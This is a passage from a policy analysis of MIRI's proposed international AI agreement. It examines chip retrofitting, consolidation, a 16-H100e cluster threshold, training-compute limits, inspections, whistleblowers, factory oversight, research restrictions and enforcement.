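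None of these devices is ready for use against a state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years. MIRI thinks retrofitting could then take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. If both steps took three to four years in total and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, each unlocked chip could by then do work that takes 27 to 81 chips today. Retrofitting is still faster than waiting for new chips with built-in mechanisms to spread, but governments would need another way to control the old chips until it was finished.

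### Moving, buying and switching off chips

As an interim measure, MIRI proposes gathering the chips where inspectors can monitor them. Large data centers would keep their current locations and owners. Owners of clusters smaller than about 1,000 H100e would move their chips into bigger sites and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. This would reduce the number of places to inspect. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts exist worldwide, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully, monitors a little over 700 declared facilities.

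Moving chips costs money, and some could not be moved until new buildings were ready. Moving the chips also makes them easier to destroy. MIRI counts this as an advantage because the threat of losing the chips would deter a state from breaking the agreement, though a government that feared a surprise attack would probably disagree.

Buying chips works best with small owners, who are hard to find but may come forward for money. Buying all 31 million H100e that existed in mid-2026 at $25,000 each would cost about $775 billion, somewhat less than companies now invest in AI in a year. Some owners might hold out for more, since locks on new chips would make unlocked ones scarce. The US government could compel them to sell, because the Constitution lets it take private property for public use if it pays compensation.

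A government that has bought chips can store them, fit them with controls or destroy them, but only destruction is permanent. MIRI estimates that if countries decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain behind them, a state that wanted to build dangerous AI might need a decade or more to rebuild. It still advises against general destruction, because people can safely use the chips to run existing models and it thinks monitoring can work.

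Switching chips off is quicker and needs no new technology. Inspectors from the rival state could watch the disconnected machines, and a power meter would show whether a large site had restarted. But owners would lose all the income from their chips. A shutdown is also a weaker safeguard than destruction, since a state could expel the inspectors and turn the chips back on.

### The 16-chip rule

Governments can't watch every chip, so they have to decide which clusters are too small to monitor. MIRI's proposal would require any cluster larger than 16 H100e to be in a registered, monitored site. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s.

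The cluster rule supports limits on training. The proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would need five years to reach 10²⁴.

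The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the banned level of computation, when MIRI expects governments to have registered them, and some of the methods it considers most useful to domestic authorities.

| Cluster (H100e) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration | Useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Owners' reports, sales records, satellite images |
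| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Owners' reports, sales records, satellite images |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Owners' reports, inspections, purchase |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Owners' reports, purchase, sting operations |

For all but the largest clusters, registration is due at about the time the cluster could finish a forbidden run. Judging by the last row, the treaty's 120-day deadline also seems unrealistic for the smallest clusters.

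The rule adds up the speed of all the chips in a cluster, so designers couldn't escape it by making weaker chips, as Nvidia did with the H20. A cluster of 107 H20s would reach the limit. But many data centers that do no AI work might also need monitoring, because 320 to 800 server processors, at 0.02 to 0.05 H100e each, would reach it too. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research is more lenient, saying that most CPUs and gaming cards are too weak to need monitoring for now.

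MIRI usually describes the limit in terms of speed, but the formal definition in its proposal also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the total for 16 H100s. Fourteen H20s, with 96 GB each, would exceed the memory limit despite having the combined speed of only two H100s. Three of Apple's 512 GB desktops might exceed it too, if their shared memory counted as accelerator memory.

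The memory test is meant to hinder training across many small sites. Barnett's 2026 analysis, which cites work by Rahman, includes a memory cap as one possible response if such training improves. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so 1,280 GB can support a model of at most 80 billion weights. Low-communication training normally requires each site to hold the whole model, so a cap of 128 GB would limit a network of such sites to about 8 billion weights. The cap is less effective if sites keep some data in ordinary memory or divide the model among themselves, though both tend to slow training.

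Chips in different places can also count as one cluster if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second or if the chips work together on one job. The bandwidth threshold is too high to catch low-communication training, which needed only 1 to 5 gigabits per second in simulations. To catch it, inspectors would have to discover that separate sites are working together. Twenty-one sets of 16 H100s would cost about $10 million and could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, before any losses from working over the internet.

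*Verifying International Agreements on AI* has a much narrower scope, covering only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Three thousand H100s could do about 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, ten times MIRI's limit. This scope would leave universities, hobbyists and most companies alone. It suits rules for frontier developers, such as a required safety test before release, but it couldn't support a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. States would still have to rule out large scattered collections of chips.

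### Checking what monitored chips do

Registered chips without locks can still train a forbidden model, so inspectors need to know how owners use them. One method is to restrict the links between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's text output but not the data for training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that auditors could use cameras and cable inspections to check that nobody has reconnected the groups.

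A rough calculation suggests that a link limit would hinder training across groups without reliably preventing it. By Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6, 128 H100e could produce about 280,000 tokens per second, or about 1 MB of output per second. At that speed, an ordinary gradient for a 70-billion-weight model would take about 35 hours to send, which rules out normal training. But a compressed update of about 2 GB, like those in the Covenant-72B run, would take half an hour.

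Inspectors can also check the computing jobs themselves. Owners would log their jobs, and inspectors would rerun a sample on computers that both states trust. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari rates this record-keeping as ready for deployment, but it leaves out privately run data centers. Ansari also reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who disguise their work.

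### Why the limits would have to fall

To keep the same capability out of reach, the limits on training and on the size of unmonitored clusters would both have to fall as fast as training methods improve, which could be anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The cluster limit would soon cover home computers. An RTX 5090 gaming card has a speed of 0.42 H100e, so a limit that started at 16 H100e would fall to the speed of one card after 3.3 years at the 3-fold rate, 1.6 years at the 10-fold rate and about 11 months at the 60-fold rate. Barnett and colleagues give monitoring of consumer computers their lowest grade for technological readiness.

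Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues want the EU to raise its compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because developers now use far more computation than when the law was written. Raising the threshold makes sense for a rule meant to cover only the largest models of the day, but it would be counterproductive in an agreement meant to prevent developers from reaching a particular capability.

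Lowering a limit would also be a political decision. MIRI's proposal would let the head of its technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. The United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change for longer, and either could refuse if it had come to depend on its unmonitored chips.

### Inspections and whistleblowers

To find unregistered chips, MIRI's proposal would let a country request a visit to any suspicious site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would receive at most 20 such visits a year. That might be enough to follow up good leads, but it is far fewer than the 2,650 random visits a year that would be needed, based on Parshall's figures, to find one American network of small sites.

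A more serious weakness in the draft is that a visit would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the rival would have to decide what to do without seeing the site.

Whistleblowers can reveal sites that inspectors would not think to visit. MIRI proposes banning retaliation, cancelling confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting, and offering asylum to informants and their families. It treats cash rewards as optional because a government might see them as paying its citizens to betray it. Whistleblower programs need little new technology, so states could start them before any of the hardware is ready.

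How well whistleblowing works depends on the size of the project. Suppose that each participant independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year. The chance that nobody reports it that year is 82% with 20 participants and less than 1% with 500. Real participants would not be independent, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them. But a project with hundreds of staff would still be much riskier to run than one with a few dozen. Interviews with researchers and technicians could add some evidence, if inspectors could tell when people were lying.

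### Oversight of chip factories

Factory oversight keeps new chips out of the unlocked stock. Under MIRI's proposal, monitors would track each AI chip from the factory, through packaging and sale, to a registered site. Factories that refused monitoring would have to stop making AI chips. The parties could also limit total production so that no state could stockpile chips before leaving the agreement.

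Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC production process, which MIRI thinks only two or three plants support. China's growing chip industry makes oversight harder, and Ansari warns that oversight will become less practical as production spreads. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent, as it let inspectors monitor the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, but a chip's function is harder to recognise than a missile's. MIRI suggests looking for features such as large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, but gaming cards and some inference chips, such as Groq's, lack this memory.

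Barnett and colleagues discuss a complete halt to the production of new AI chips. Rivals could verify the halt with satellites and electricity data, without seeing how anyone used existing chips. It would sacrifice the benefits of new chips for medicine, science and business. They suggest that a halt might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips or research. This seems too optimistic, because if algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, after 20 years existing chips would be about 3.5 billion times as effective at training.

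### Limits on research

MIRI would also restrict research that makes the other limits less effective, including research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across unmonitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

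MIRI argues that a research ban is feasible because few people do the most important work. It estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier progress. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Small teams can also test ideas on ordinary computers, which makes a research ban much harder to enforce than a ban on large data centers.

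Many scientists would object to secrecy and to officials deciding which questions they may study. MIRI accepts that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argues that limiting hardware alone would fail because algorithms would keep improving. As a precedent, it cites the US law that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment someone creates it. It is unsettled whether the US constitution allows that law to bind private citizens, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided the question. MIRI also cites US export rules on encryption, a less encouraging precedent because strong encryption software spread worldwide while the rules were in force.

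AI systems that do research make enforcement harder still. MIRI's proposal would let people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these models did not seem able to advance AI much by themselves. That assumption is now doubtful, given METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. Barnett and colleagues suggest that developers could instruct their models to refuse to do AI research. But users can remove refusals from open-weight models, so an agreement might also need to include monitoring of how people run them.

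### Privacy, power and enforcement

Companies would worry that inspectors could steal their models, and a system that tracks chips and researchers could help a government spy on its citizens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends limiting checks to large-scale computing, keeping the data confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any action that disables chips. MIRI's plan needs access to much smaller sites, so the privacy objection to it is stronger. MIRI admits that its plan creates some authoritarian risk, but argues that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could control a superintelligent system. This argument will persuade only people who think such a system is realistic.

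MIRI also accepts that its plan would harm industry and financial markets and give up the American lead in AI. The United States would therefore have to believe that the danger was greater than these losses. MIRI acknowledges that governments aren't yet willing to make such an agreement.

A state could also leave the agreement. MIRI's proposal requires 12 months' notice and the removal or destruction of the departing state's large clusters, but a government that had decided to race to develop advanced AI would have little reason to comply. Other states could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or air strikes on data centers. Critics could reasonably fear that such attacks would start a war between nuclear powers. MIRI argues that explicit rules for using force would deter violations and make misunderstandings less likely.

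### What each measure reaches

| Unlocked hardware | Measures that reach it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy chips in large data centers | Registry, inspections, retrofit, shutdown | Unlocked chips under watch until a retrofit is ready, probably for three to four years |
| Legacy chips in small clusters | Owners' reports, purchase, moving to monitored sites | Clusters of up to 16 H100e, and slightly larger ones that take until the second year to find |
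| Gaming cards, personal computers and phones | Sales checks, and the cluster rule if someone gathers them | Nearly all of them, including about 20 million H100e in gaming cards |
| Server processors and other general-purpose chips | The cluster rule, if it counts them | Most of the 2 to 5 million H100e in servers, busy with ordinary work |
| New chips below the legal definition | Factory oversight, and a cluster rule that adds up total speed and memory | Small clusters |
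| Smuggled chips | Sales records, purchase, sting operations, inspections | An unknown part of the roughly 660,000 H100e that had reached China by the end of 2025 |
| Secret government sites | Foreign intelligence, whistleblowers, requested inspections | Possibly sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e |
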